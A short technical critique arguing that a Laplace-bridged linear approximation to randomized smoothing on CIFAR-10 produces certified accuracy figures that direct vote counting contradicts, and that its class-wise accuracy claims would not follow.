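The first and last rows can't both describe the smoothed classifier. If the correct class won a majority of the noisy votes on 85.4% of images, counting 100,000 votes directly would confirm it on nearly all of them. Direct counting confirms it on 8.4%. The Laplace-bridged figures therefore describe the approximation and are not valid certificates for the ordinary smoothed classifier.

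The linear assumption is the most likely cause. It is reasonable for very small changes, but noise at σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 27.7. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the Dirichlet step when the scores vary little, but it doesn't cover the difference between the linear approximation and the real network.

They report no class-wise accuracy, and even if the certificates were valid, their higher average accuracy would not be evidence of a smaller accuracy gap between classes. The assumption also rules out shrinking decision regions, since smoothing doesn't move the boundary of a two-class linear classifier. Class-wise results from this method would mostly reflect how well the unsmoothed network recognizes each class, regardless of how real noise changes its decision regions.
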